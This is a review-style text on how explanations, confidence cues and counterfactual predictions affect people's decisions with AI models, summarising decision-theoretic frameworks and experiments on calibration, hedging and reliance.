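The published proof relies on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. A radiologist with a sharp scan could blur it and then do exactly what a colleague with a blurred copy would do, so the first radiologist can always do at least as well, whatever the decision and however serious each mistake would be. Economists call the blurred copy a *garbling* of the sharp scan, which means that someone could make the copy from the scan by processing it or adding noise, without knowing whether the patient is ill. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one signal is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the second must be a garbling of the first.

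A heat map is a garbling of the photograph and the output, and the output is itself a garbling of the photograph, because the model computes it from the photograph. As Guo, Ustun and Hullman note in a corollary, an ideal decision-maker who has all the inputs gains nothing from the model's prediction either. If Proposition 1 were a reason to remove the heat map, it would also be a reason to remove the word "melanoma". The researchers conclude instead that designers who expect an explanation to help are assuming that users do not make ideal use of the information they already have.

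Whether the proposition applies to the scanner note depends on what the doctor can see. The note is new information if nothing in the scan identifies the scanner. But if the fault leaves faint stripes across the image, an ideal decision-maker with the scan would already have noticed them and known what they meant, so the note would add nothing.

### Who can benefit from an explanation

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) points out that, in classical information theory, an intercepted message in code contains a great deal of information about an opponent's plans even if nobody can decode it. A decoded copy would add nothing for a reader with unlimited computing power, but everyone else may need it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn, and by this measure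 computation can create information. Its examples include AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. An explanation could likewise help users by doing some of their computation.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two kinds of imperfect decision-maker who could gain from an explanation. The first works from a degraded version of the inputs, like a tired dermatologist who misses the lower edge of a mole. A heat map might show the dermatologist what they missed, if reading it takes less effort than examining the whole photograph. The second has accurate beliefs but chooses unreliably, perhaps in haste, and might compare the explanation with their own knowledge to judge whether the output is right. A dermatologist would have some reason to accept "melanoma" if the heat map highlighted an irregular border, and a reason to doubt it if the map highlighted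 a ruler.

Such comparisons require relevant knowledge. A person who knows nothing about how moles or model outputs relate to cancer can't tell whether the highlighted area is the right one. To help that person, the display would have to give information directly about the state, such as how likely the output is to be right. Heat maps can therefore help only people whose knowledge falls between that of the wholly uninformed person and that of the ideal decision-maker.

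People leave a lot of information unused. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or fake and could then revise their judgements after seeing a model's prediction. The researchers calculated how well an ideal decision-maker could do with each set of judgements. The model's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgements about 15%. Their revised judgements contained only about 30%, even though they had seen the predictions. The earlier analysis by Guo, Hartline and colleagues found that, of seven features of the videos, a flickering face was the one the model used best and people used worst. Seeing the predictions closed only part of that gap.

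The 2025 paper also reports an experiment on whether an explanation can direct people to information they lack. The researchers asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revise their estimates after seeing a model's predictions. They renamed two of the features "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that only the model could use them. One group saw only the predictions. Another also saw SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features, for example showing that the lack of a fireplace took $13,300 off the predicted price. A third group saw the SHAP values with highlighting on the features that gave the model information missing from people's estimates.

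The prediction alone reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. The reduction was no greater with SHAP values, at 5.88 points, but it was 6.94 points with highlighting. Highlighting did not help beside a second model that used only the four features people could understand. For that model, the error fell by 5.31 points when highlighting was shown, compared with an average of 5.96 across all three displays. These results fit the theory well, but the researchers designed the task so that the first model would have information that people lacked, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

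### Three values of an explanation

The ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation, so researchers have to measure its value for real users in some other way. Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three quantities for this.

The *theoretic value* is the difference between the best score with all the inputs and the best score with none. It is the same for every explanation because it measures the most anyone could gain on the task from looking at individual cases. The *human-complementary value* is what an ideal decision-maker would gain by adding the inputs to people's existing decisions. This assumes that any information people use shows up in their decisions. The *behavioural value* is the change in people's average score when they see the explanation, and measuring it requires an experiment with an output-only condition.

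Suppose every scan in the biopsy example has the scanner's serial number in one corner, where doctors never look, and only the flag and the serial number matter. The doctors biopsy exactly the 40 flagged patients. The designers then highlight the serial number on scans from the faulty machine, and the doctors cancel the biopsies for 9 of those 15 patients, 3 of whom are ill.

| Quantity | Scores compared | Result |
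|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | Best score with all inputs, and with none | 0.605 − 0.50 = 0.105 |
| Human-complementary value | Best score with doctors' decisions and all inputs, and with doctors' decisions alone | 0.605 − 0.58 = 0.025 |
| Behavioural value | Doctors' own score with the highlighting, and without | 0.595 − 0.58 = 0.015 |

The highlighting achieved 60% of the gain that was possible for these doctors (0.015 out of 0.025). A researcher who knew only the behavioural value, 0.015, might dismiss it as trivial. Researchers can also use the first two quantities to avoid pointless experiments, since a task on which people have almost nothing to gain can't show whether an explanation is any good. The same problem makes the small average effects that meta-analyses report harder to interpret.

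Real tasks show similar gaps between the first two quantities. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of estimating house prices from the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the building material. These features cut the average error by 24.2 percentage points for an ideal decision-maker who knows only the overall distribution of prices, but by only 9 points for one who also has people's own estimates. This means people had already used much of the information in the features.

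The behavioural value can be negative. If the news about the scanner made doctors distrust all 40 flags, they would do no biopsies and their score would fall from 0.58 to 0.50, even though the same news is worth 0.025 to an ideal decision-maker. Whitmeyer (2023) proves in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* that, within a broad class of rules for revising beliefs, Bayes' rule is the only one that both guarantees that more information never hurts and makes additional information useful for at least some decision. People who overreact to evidence can end up worse off than if they had seen none. Those who underreact do at least as well as they would with no evidence, but they may still do worse with more information than with less.

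### The chest X-ray demonstration

Guo, Ustun and Hullman demonstrated the first step on real data, using hospital records and chest X-rays. The state was whether a patient's heart was functioning abnormally, which they determined from two blood tests. They kept the scores of the biopsy task, with 0.5 for doing nothing. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the best score without any information about the individual patient. They concluded that explanations could help on this task.

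They then trained a model on the X-rays and generated four types of explanation. Two, SHAP and a similar method called LIME, scored how much each part of the image contributed to the output. The other two were examples: the most similar X-ray with the same output, and the most similar X-ray with a different output. For each type, the researchers calculated how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the explanation and no X-ray. The examples provided more useful information than LIME or SHAP, but all four fell far short of 0.12. Even with the best of them, a doctor would have to get most of the useful information from the X-ray.

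This ranking is weak evidence about which explanation doctors should see, because it measures how well an explanation would replace the X-ray, whereas doctors normally have the X-ray and need help reading it. The researchers warn that the ranking may not match effectiveness in practice. In the experiment by Casolin and colleagues, the groups that saw similar examples accepted wrong advice more often.

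The 0.12 is also an estimate for a simplified task. No two X-rays are identical, so an ideal decision-maker who knew the records perfectly would recognize each image and know the answer. To prevent this, the researchers sorted similar X-rays into groups and calculated the best score for someone who knew only the group. Sorting discards detail, so a radiologist looking at the full image may have more to gain than 0.12. The paper advises that any later experiment on people also use the grouped images, because otherwise participants could exceed the calculated maximum. It is hard to see how a realistic study with radiologists could follow this advice.

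Choosing 0.5 also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. When the right utility function is uncertain, the researchers suggest repeating the calculation for a range of functions and reporting the lowest value.

### How far the ideal can guide the design of real displays

No doctor knows how often every combination of scan, output and illness occurs. The framework assumes that the ideal decision-maker does, but only to find the highest score that people could reach. Because of this assumption, information with a value of zero may still help a real person. For example, the note "Trained on adults only" might help a paediatrician, but its value is zero because the ideal decision-maker already knows how the model performs on children. Similarly, the highlighting in the house-price experiment was useful because the researchers had computed it from real sale prices and other people's estimates,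 which gave participants the benefit of statistics they had never seen.

Participants in experiments may not know what they are supposed to achieve. Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that researchers must at least tell them the possible actions and states, the prior and the scoring rule. A participant who thinks that missing an illness is the worst possible error will order many biopsies, and will look irrational if the researchers score missed illnesses and unnecessary biopsies equally.

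Proposition 1 also leaves out users who don't have the model's inputs. Suppose a hospital sends a family doctor the flag but not the scan. If the faulty scanner leaves stripes and a heat map highlights them, the family doctor can separate the 15 doubtful flags from the other 25, which raises the best possible score from 0.58 to 0.605. The same heat map adds nothing for an ideal radiologist who has the scan. Credit applicants, like CK in the Austrian case, are often in the family doctor's position because they don't know which of their data the system used.

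Users may also know things that the model doesn't, such as that a patient has recently lost weight. Proposition 1 still holds, because the explanation is still a garbling of the inputs and the output, but a maximum calculated from recorded data could be too low. Guo, Hartline and colleagues propose testing for this by adding people's decisions to the recorded data and seeing whether the ideal decision-maker's score goes up. If it does, the decisions contain information that the records lack. Guo, Wu and colleagues found that radiologists' written reports added information to the outputs of each of five chest X-ray models, and that each model added information to the reports. This is a good reason to combine the reports with the models' outputs, though the radiologists may have had no private knowledge and simply read the images better than the models did.

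A more basic objection is that people want explanations for reasons other than making a better decision about the case at hand. The framework can cover some of these reasons if the task is defined differently. For an engineer who wants to learn what is wrong with a model, Guo, Ustun and Hullman define the action as the corrected model and the utility as its accuracy on new cases. For a refused borrower, the action could be whether to contest the refusal, and the state could be whether the lender used incorrect data. But the right that the CJEU upheld for CK doesn't depend on whether the explanation would help CK make a better decision.

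A reader of Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* raised a related difficulty. Suppose an AI counsellor correctly advises a student not to major in physics because she is likely to regret it, and explains that the department mistreats women. The student might enrol out of indignation, acting on values that the counsellor's measure of regret doesn't include. The explanation would then have made her decision worse by that measure, but the reader thought she should have it anyway. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases in which the decision problem may be wrongly specified. The paper leaves those cases to future work.

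## Confidence cues

A confidence cue such as "87%" can help even users who know too little to judge a heat map. Whether it improves their decisions depends on how well the number separates right outputs from wrong ones, and on whether the user can do better than the model when the number is low.

### Where the number comes from

A classifier's confidence score is usually the highest of its scores for the possible answers, after those scores are scaled to add up to one. Language models can provide a similar number. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and recorded the probability each model gave to A, B, C and D as the next piece of text. Short written answers to trivia questions have no fixed list of alternatives, so the researchers showed a version of GPT-4o its own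 answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

Companies don't always release these internal probabilities. Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, asked GPT-5-mini each question 20 times, so if 17 of the 20 answers were B, the confidence in B was 85%. They grouped free-text answers by meaning before counting, since different wordings can mean the same thing.

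The simplest method is to ask the model for a numerical confidence score. Xu and colleagues also did this, and averaged the scores given with the most common answer. After they corrected both these averages and the rates of agreement using questions with known answers, the averages predicted correctness better.

Different methods can give very different confidence figures for the same output. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), GPT-4.1 picked puzzle pieces based on a person's descriptions. The internal probability of the piece it picked averaged 97%, but only 53% of its picks were correct. When the researchers separately asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, its pick averaged 55%.

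### Measuring calibration

To find out whether scores are calibrated, researchers group outputs with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share that were right. Suppose a tool has given 100 outputs with three different scores. (The figures are invented.)

| Score shown | Outputs | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
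| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which averages the gaps and gives more weight to larger groups:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |conf_b − acc_b|,

where *n_b* is the number of outputs in group *b*, *N* is the total, and *conf_b* and *acc_b* are the group's average score and accuracy. For this tool it is 0.20 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.105. The tool is overconfident, with an average score of 83.5% and an accuracy of 73%. The ECE alone wouldn't reveal this, because it treats scores that are too high and too low alike.

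Calibration is fairly easy to repair. If the designers changed every displayed 80% to 70% and every 95% to 80%, the ECE on these cases would fall to zero. But 10 of the 50 highest-scoring outputs would still be wrong, and nothing on the screen would distinguish them from the other 40. A tool that displayed 73% beside every output would also be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help users decide which outputs to check.

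So researchers also measure *discrimination*, usually by the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every right output scores higher than every wrong one. The tool in the table has an AUC of 0.60 both before and after the relabelling. In the puzzle experiment, asking GPT-4.1 for its estimates, instead of reading the internal probabilities, cut the ECE from 0.44 to 0.15 but left the AUC at about 0.65.

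*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published AUC values for language models on realistic factual questions and found that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. That is well above chance, but withholding low-scoring answers to reduce errors still removes many correct ones. In one of the paper's examples, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to reach an error rate of 5%.

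### The forms a cue can take

A designer can show a confidence score as a percentage or as a frequency, such as "correct 8 times out of 10 on similar cases". Labels such as "high" and "low" are quicker to read but less precise. If "high" covers everything above 80%, a dermatologist who sees that label can't tell whether the score is 81% or 99%.

In a chatbot's reply the cue is often a hedge, and people distinguish finely between hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 92% of the time when it began "I'm completely sure it's". They relied on it 68% of the time when it began with the neutral "I would answer it's", so a reply without a hedge also encourages reliance.

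A single confidence score is of little use for a long reply that is only partly right. Designers can instead highlight the uncertain passages, for example by colouring words the model gave a low probability. But a word can have a low probability merely because there were several good ways to say the same thing. Comparing the meanings of several sampled replies avoids this problem but requires more computing.

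A shortlist expresses uncertainty by its length. The technique known as *conformal prediction* produces shortlists with a guarantee, and it works with almost any model that gives probabilities:

1. The designers choose a target, say 90%, and collect 999 past cases that have known diagnoses and played no part in training.
2. For each case, they record the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
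3. They find the cut-off that 900 of these 999 probabilities reach. Suppose it is 0.08.
4. For a new patient, the screen lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.08.

If new patients resemble the past ones, the list will contain the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. A mole that is easy to diagnose might get a list of one, and a hard one might get a list of five. (The general rule for *n* past cases and a target of 1 − α is that the cut-off must include (n + 1)(1 − α) of them, rounded up.) The guarantee is an average over all patients, so the list could contain the true diagnosis for 95% of common lesions and only 50% of rare ones and still meet the target. The guarantee also no longer applies if the tool moves to a clinic with a different mix of patients.

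### How a cue can improve decisions

The main way a confidence cue can help is by telling users which cases deserve their own effort. Suppose two doctors, Ito and Ruiz, use the same tool, and each diagnoses 75% of cases correctly without it. (These figures are invented too.)

| Accuracy | High-scoring half of cases | Low-scoring half | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Dr Ito | 75% | 75% | 75% |
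| Dr Ruiz | 90% | 60% | 75% |

If Ito accepts the high-scoring outputs and diagnoses the other cases herself, she will be right 85% of the time, more often than she or the tool would be alone. With the same policy, Ruiz will be right 77.5% of the time, less often than if he accepted every output. The scores are equally good for both doctors, but Ruiz does worse because he struggles with the same cases as the tool.

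Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found this problem in an early and influential experiment, reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. Since the participants were not experts, the screen showed how many people in ten with each characteristic earned that much. The participants practised on 20 cases, then judged 40 more, first alone and then with the option of switching to the model's prediction. Half of the participants saw the model's confidence.

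The confidence scores helped people rely on the model more when it was more likely to be right. When the score was above 80%, people who could see it switched to the model significantly more often than people who could not. Those who saw no scores switched about equally often whether or not the model was likely to be right. The pattern held even for participants who had to decide, before seeing the prediction, whether to hand the case to the model.

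But the final decisions were no more accurate with the scores than without them. On the high-scoring cases, participants already agreed with the model most of the time, so there were few answers to correct. On the low-scoring cases, their own judgement was still slightly worse than the model's, so relying on it instead did not help. The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status from the model and telling them so, but this made no significant difference. The advantage was small, since the model's accuracy on test data fell only from 84% to 83% without that information.

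In a second experiment, nine more people saw no confidence score, but a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. They switched about as often on low-scoring cases as on high-scoring ones, as did people who had seen only the prediction. Nine people are too few to show how scores compare with explanations. The first experiment was also small, with nine people for each of its eight combinations of conditions, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

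People were also nearly as accurate as the model on this task, as they were right 65% of the time on their own and the model was right 75% of the time. The gap is often wider now. Xu and colleagues collected answers from more than 420 people to questions on general knowledge, long documents, reasoning and the detection of deception. On the test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer of several people was right 49.9% of the time. When they used confidence scores to choose between the model's answer and the people's, the best rule was right 69.3% of the time.

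One reason was that people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule could have reached only about 78%. Another was that the scores were bad at identifying those questions. On the three deception tasks, where human oversight might matter most, their AUC was about 0.5, no better than chance. The participants were not experts, who would presumably have been right more often when the model was wrong.

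### Experiments with scores beside a prediction

In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2025) returned to the census task but raised the income threshold to $100,000 to account for inflation. Their 112 participants (120 according to the abstract) each judged 16 cases, four from each combination of model confidence (high or low) and difficulty for people (easy or hard). One group saw only the prediction. A second also saw its probability, a third also saw how often the model correctly identified each income class, and a fourth saw all of this plus charts of the most influential facts.

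Papantonis and Belle concluded that uncertainty estimates were enough to improve people's accuracy, and that the charts improved their understanding of the model but did not improve accuracy further. All three groups that saw a probability were significantly more accurate than the model's 75% accuracy, but the group that saw only the prediction was not.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The prediction-only group also improved significantly on its own unaided answers, while the third and fourth groups, which had more information than the second, did not, though they had started out more accurate and so had less room to improve. Significant improvement in both the prediction-only group and the group also shown the probability doesn't establish that accuracy rose more with the probability than with the prediction alone, which is the evidence needed to credit the probability.

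Participants in the study improved mainly on cases where they were unsure and the model's probability was high. This is consistent with people using the probability to decide when to defer to the model. But the group shown only the model's predictions also improved significantly on these cases, so people's own doubt may have been enough to prompt them to defer.

A display can also change what people believe about a model without changing how they use it. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, separated three kinds of information: the model's confidence in each prediction, its stated accuracy (60% or 90%), and the accuracy people observed (55% or 95%). The table shows the effects after people had seen the model perform, as the difference in standard deviations between the high and low versions.

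| Information | Effect on belief in the model's accuracy | Effect on switching to its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.75 |

People who saw high scores thought the model was more accurate than people who saw low scores did, but they were hardly more likely to switch to its predictions. Their own observations had by far the largest effect on switching.

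This result may differ from that of the earlier census experiment, in which scores clearly affected switching, because the two studies made different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared high-scoring and low-scoring cases from the same model, while Rechkemmer and Yin compared people who saw generally high scores with people who saw generally low ones. Both results make sense if people use scores to rank a model's outputs and rely on experience to decide how far to trust the model overall.

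### Confidence in a language model's prose

Most chatbot users never see a confidence score and have to judge an answer from its wording. Steyvers and colleagues measured how much information users lose as a result. In the first part of the study, 122 people read the models' answers with their usual explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the users' estimates had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60.

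The researchers showed another 179 people explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the internal score, with "I am not sure" for low scores and "I am sure" for high ones. They kept only the judgements where the two happened to match. Users' estimates became better calibrated and discriminated better, but their answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. With the hedges, users could better judge when to doubt the model, but they still lacked the knowledge to choose a better answer. They were in Dr Ruiz's position. They gave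 the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one they were right in 33% of cases, while the answers they rejected were right in 39%.

Hedges did improve accuracy in an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They asked 404 people to answer medical questions with or without the replies of a fictional AI search engine. When the replies contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", people trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. An exploratory analysis suggested that the improvement came from less overreliance on wrong replies, though some remained. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. (Poelitz and colleagues describe the hedges in this study as having left accuracy unchanged, but the original paper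 reports an increase.)

### Two candidates instead of one

A system can also signal uncertainty by showing a second answer. Xu and colleagues tested this on 191 questions for which GPT-5-mini's confidence was lowest. People saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, and then gave their own. The display had no coverage guarantee, and on such hard questions both answers could easily be wrong.

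Human accuracy on the 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller increase was not statistically significant. The questions the model answered correctly were the minority but accounted for about two thirds of the overall gain.

Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign of overreliance. That is plausible, but accuracy did not fall on the questions the model got wrong, so the result is better evidence that the display did not help people catch errors than that it misled them. In their qualitative analysis, participants fixed on the first candidate and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. If that is common, a shortlist ordered by probability may work much like a single answer.

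### Explaining the uncertainty in words

Users can't tell from a confidence score of 60% why a model is uncertain. If the system also reported that two of its sources disagree, users could check those sources. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a way to generate such statements. Software first finds the passages in a claim and in the evidence that agree or conflict and that most affect the model's certainty. A language model then describes how those passages raise or lower that certainty.

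Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested explanations of this kind on 208 people. Jingyi Sun, who developed the method with three of the same researchers, included the experiment in a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Each participant saw eight claims, each with a verdict of true or false, a certainty percentage, and two evidence documents they could open. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also read an explanation of the uncertainty, another read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. For each claim, participants chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

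| Share of verdicts used | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Wrong verdicts | 32% | 39% | 36% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts or how well they told right verdicts from wrong ones. Participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, so judged by ratings alone, the explanations would have seemed successful. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty confusing.

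The evidence on the screen probably explains much of this result. The group without explanations was the most likely to open every document, and people who have read the sources have less need for a summary of where those sources conflict. The result may not hold for a chatbot whose users don't look at sources.

All three groups saw the certainty percentage. They used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty, regardless of explanation. This suggests that the percentage influenced them, but there was no comparison group without it, and with only eight claims, the difference could be due to the claims themselves.

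The percentage could also mislead. In one example, the system judged a claim false "with 31% certainty". If the only possible verdicts are true and false, the more likely one must have a probability of at least 50%. The researchers had derived the figure from the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, so it was not the chance that the verdict was right. A participant who read it that way might reasonably have concluded that the claim was probably true.

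### Overconfident and badly placed cues

Confidence cues that don't match a model's accuracy make decisions worse. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, 130 people monitored a classifier as it sorted images. They performed better with a calibrated classifier than with one that was highly confident whether or not it was right.

The puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues shows how important it is to place doubt beside the right outputs. In the task, a person describes a puzzle piece, and a model picks one and reports back, but the person can't see which piece it picked. The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges, with different versions of the model's messages for different groups, and asked whether they would accept each move.

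| Message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and hedges where the model's own estimates were most uncertain | 60% | 50% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A plain description of the chosen piece helped a good deal, and well-placed hedges helped more, but the researchers had placed those hedges by looking up which moves were wrong, which no working system can do. When the model's own uncertainty determined their placement, acceptance of wrong moves fell by 7 points compared with the description alone, and acceptance of right moves fell by 19. People took the hedges seriously, but the model's uncertainty estimates were no better than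 chance on these moves (AUC 0.5), so many hedges appeared beside right moves.

The same paper suggests why the estimates were so poor. When the researchers filled the board with pieces that resembled the right one, GPT-4.1's error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but its stated uncertainty hardly changed. The model tended to choose a single look-alike with nearly as much confidence as it had given the right piece. For the same reason, a skin-lesion tool might give a high score to a melanoma diagnosis when the growth is harmless.

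Confidence scores from separate systems cause another kind of distortion. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems built by different people. In one part of the game, each team agreed on its own answer, saw two systems' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then decided whether to adopt an AI answer. This part produced 1,440 such decisions. In one case, a system gave the wrong chemical element with 93% confidence, while the other gave the right one with 87%.

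Confidence did not strongly predict whether teams switched to an AI answer. When teams revised an answer, they cited agreement between the two systems in 54.8% of decisions and confidence scores in 2.2%. Decisions based on the scores were correct 52.3% of the time. That figure comes from few decisions, and the study did not assign the scores at random, so it can't show how better scores would have affected decisions. But the teams had good reason to ignore the scores, because a 93% from one system and an 87% from another are comparable only if both systems are calibrated.

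It is less clear that people notice when a single system is overconfident. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, high confidence scores increased people's belief in the model's accuracy by a similar amount whether they had seen it get 55% or 95% of cases right. People who saw the model fail almost half the time thought less of it, but apparently did not learn to discount its confidence scores.

The trivia players did learn which answers to trust. When their two systems disagreed and one was right, they picked the right one 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% later. They were experts who competed for points and found out during play how the systems had performed. By contrast, a dermatologist who accepts "benign, 95%" and sends the patient home may never find out that the score was too high.

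## Counterfactual predictions

A refused loan applicant may care less about how likely the output is to be right than about what would have changed it. Suppose that a lender's model scores applicants with the formula

score = 0.05 × income in thousands − 0.4 × missed payments

and approves anyone who scores at least 1.5. (The model is invented.) An applicant with an income of 34,000 and one missed payment scores 1.7 − 0.4 = 1.3, so the model refuses the loan. An income of 38,000 would have raised the score to exactly 1.5, and a record with no missed payment would have raised it to 1.7. The lender can truthfully tell the applicant that either change would have led to approval.

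Both statements follow from the formula alone. They would be just as true if the lender had picked the weights at random, so neither shows that the applicant would repay.

A *counterfactual prediction* states what a model would output, or what outcome it would forecast, if something were different. The statements to the applicant describe the model's output for a different input. A loan officer might instead see forecasts that approving the loan will earn 900 and refusing it will earn nothing. These forecasts use the same applicant details and differ only in the officer's action. A claim about cause and effect differs from both kinds of prediction, as the table shows.

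| Statement | What it describes | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "With an income of 38,000, the output would be 'approve'" | The model's output for a different input | Run the model on the changed input |
| "Approving will earn 900, refusing will earn nothing" | The outcome that the model forecasts for each action | Compare past forecasts with what happened after each action |
| "A pay rise would make this applicant more likely to repay" | An effect in the world | Run an experiment, or use a well-supported causal model |

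### Finding the smallest change

The best-known method for finding counterfactuals of a model's output comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. For a model *f*, an original input *x* and a desired output *y′*, it looks for the changed input *x′* that solves

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The squared term measures how far the output for the changed input is from the desired output. The second term, *d*, is the distance between the original and changed inputs. The weight λ sets how much reaching the desired output matters compared with staying close to the original input. In practice, the software solves for *x′* repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the desired one.

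Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance as

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k,

where *k* runs over the features. MAD is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between people's values for a feature and the middle value. Dividing by it puts features with different units on one scale. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squared ones, tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which are easier to read.

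Suppose that the MAD is 10 (thousand) for income and 1 for missed payments. Raising the applicant's income by 4 is then a distance of 0.4, and removing the missed payment is a distance of 1, so the income change is the smaller one. If the software searches over income, the best solution for each λ from 5 upwards leaves the score short of 1.5 by exactly 1/λ:

| λ | Income found (thousands) | Score |
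|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.0 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 36.0 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 37.8 | 1.49 |

As λ grows, the income approaches 38. (The squared term also penalises scores above the target, so a lender that needs a score of *at least* 1.5 should count only shortfalls.)

If other applicants' incomes were less spread out, with a MAD of 3 instead of 10, the same rise in income would be a distance of 1.33. Removing the missed payment would then be the smaller change, even though the model and the applicant were the same. The formula also fails if most applicants have no missed payments, because the MAD for that feature is then zero and the formula divides by it.

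Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance measure matters with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With an unscaled distance, one counterfactual required a grade average of −1.6. With the MAD-scaled distance, the counterfactuals were sensible, such as an LSAT score of 34. For two Black students, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the model's output depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

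Finding a counterfactual for an image takes almost the same mathematics as finding *adversarial perturbations*, which are changes that people can barely see but that alter a classifier's output. The smallest change that turns "melanoma" into "benign" might therefore be a faint pattern of noise. To get a statement such as "the output would be 'benign' if the mole had an even border", designers would have to restrict the search to images that could be photographs of real moles.

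### From the model to the world

The method uses no causal model and treats the inputs as independent. Wachter and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and that people can use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes. If the lender recorded the missed payment in error, the applicant can see from the statement about it what to contest. If the record is correct, the applicant can't undo the missed payment, and the statement about income is more useful. But other inputs may change along with income. If the model also used years in the current job, an applicant who changed jobs to earn 38,000 might still be refused.

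People also tend to read counterfactuals as advice about the world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise an imaginary friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group considered nine factors, including education, expensive haircuts and owning an office plant. A second group also learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

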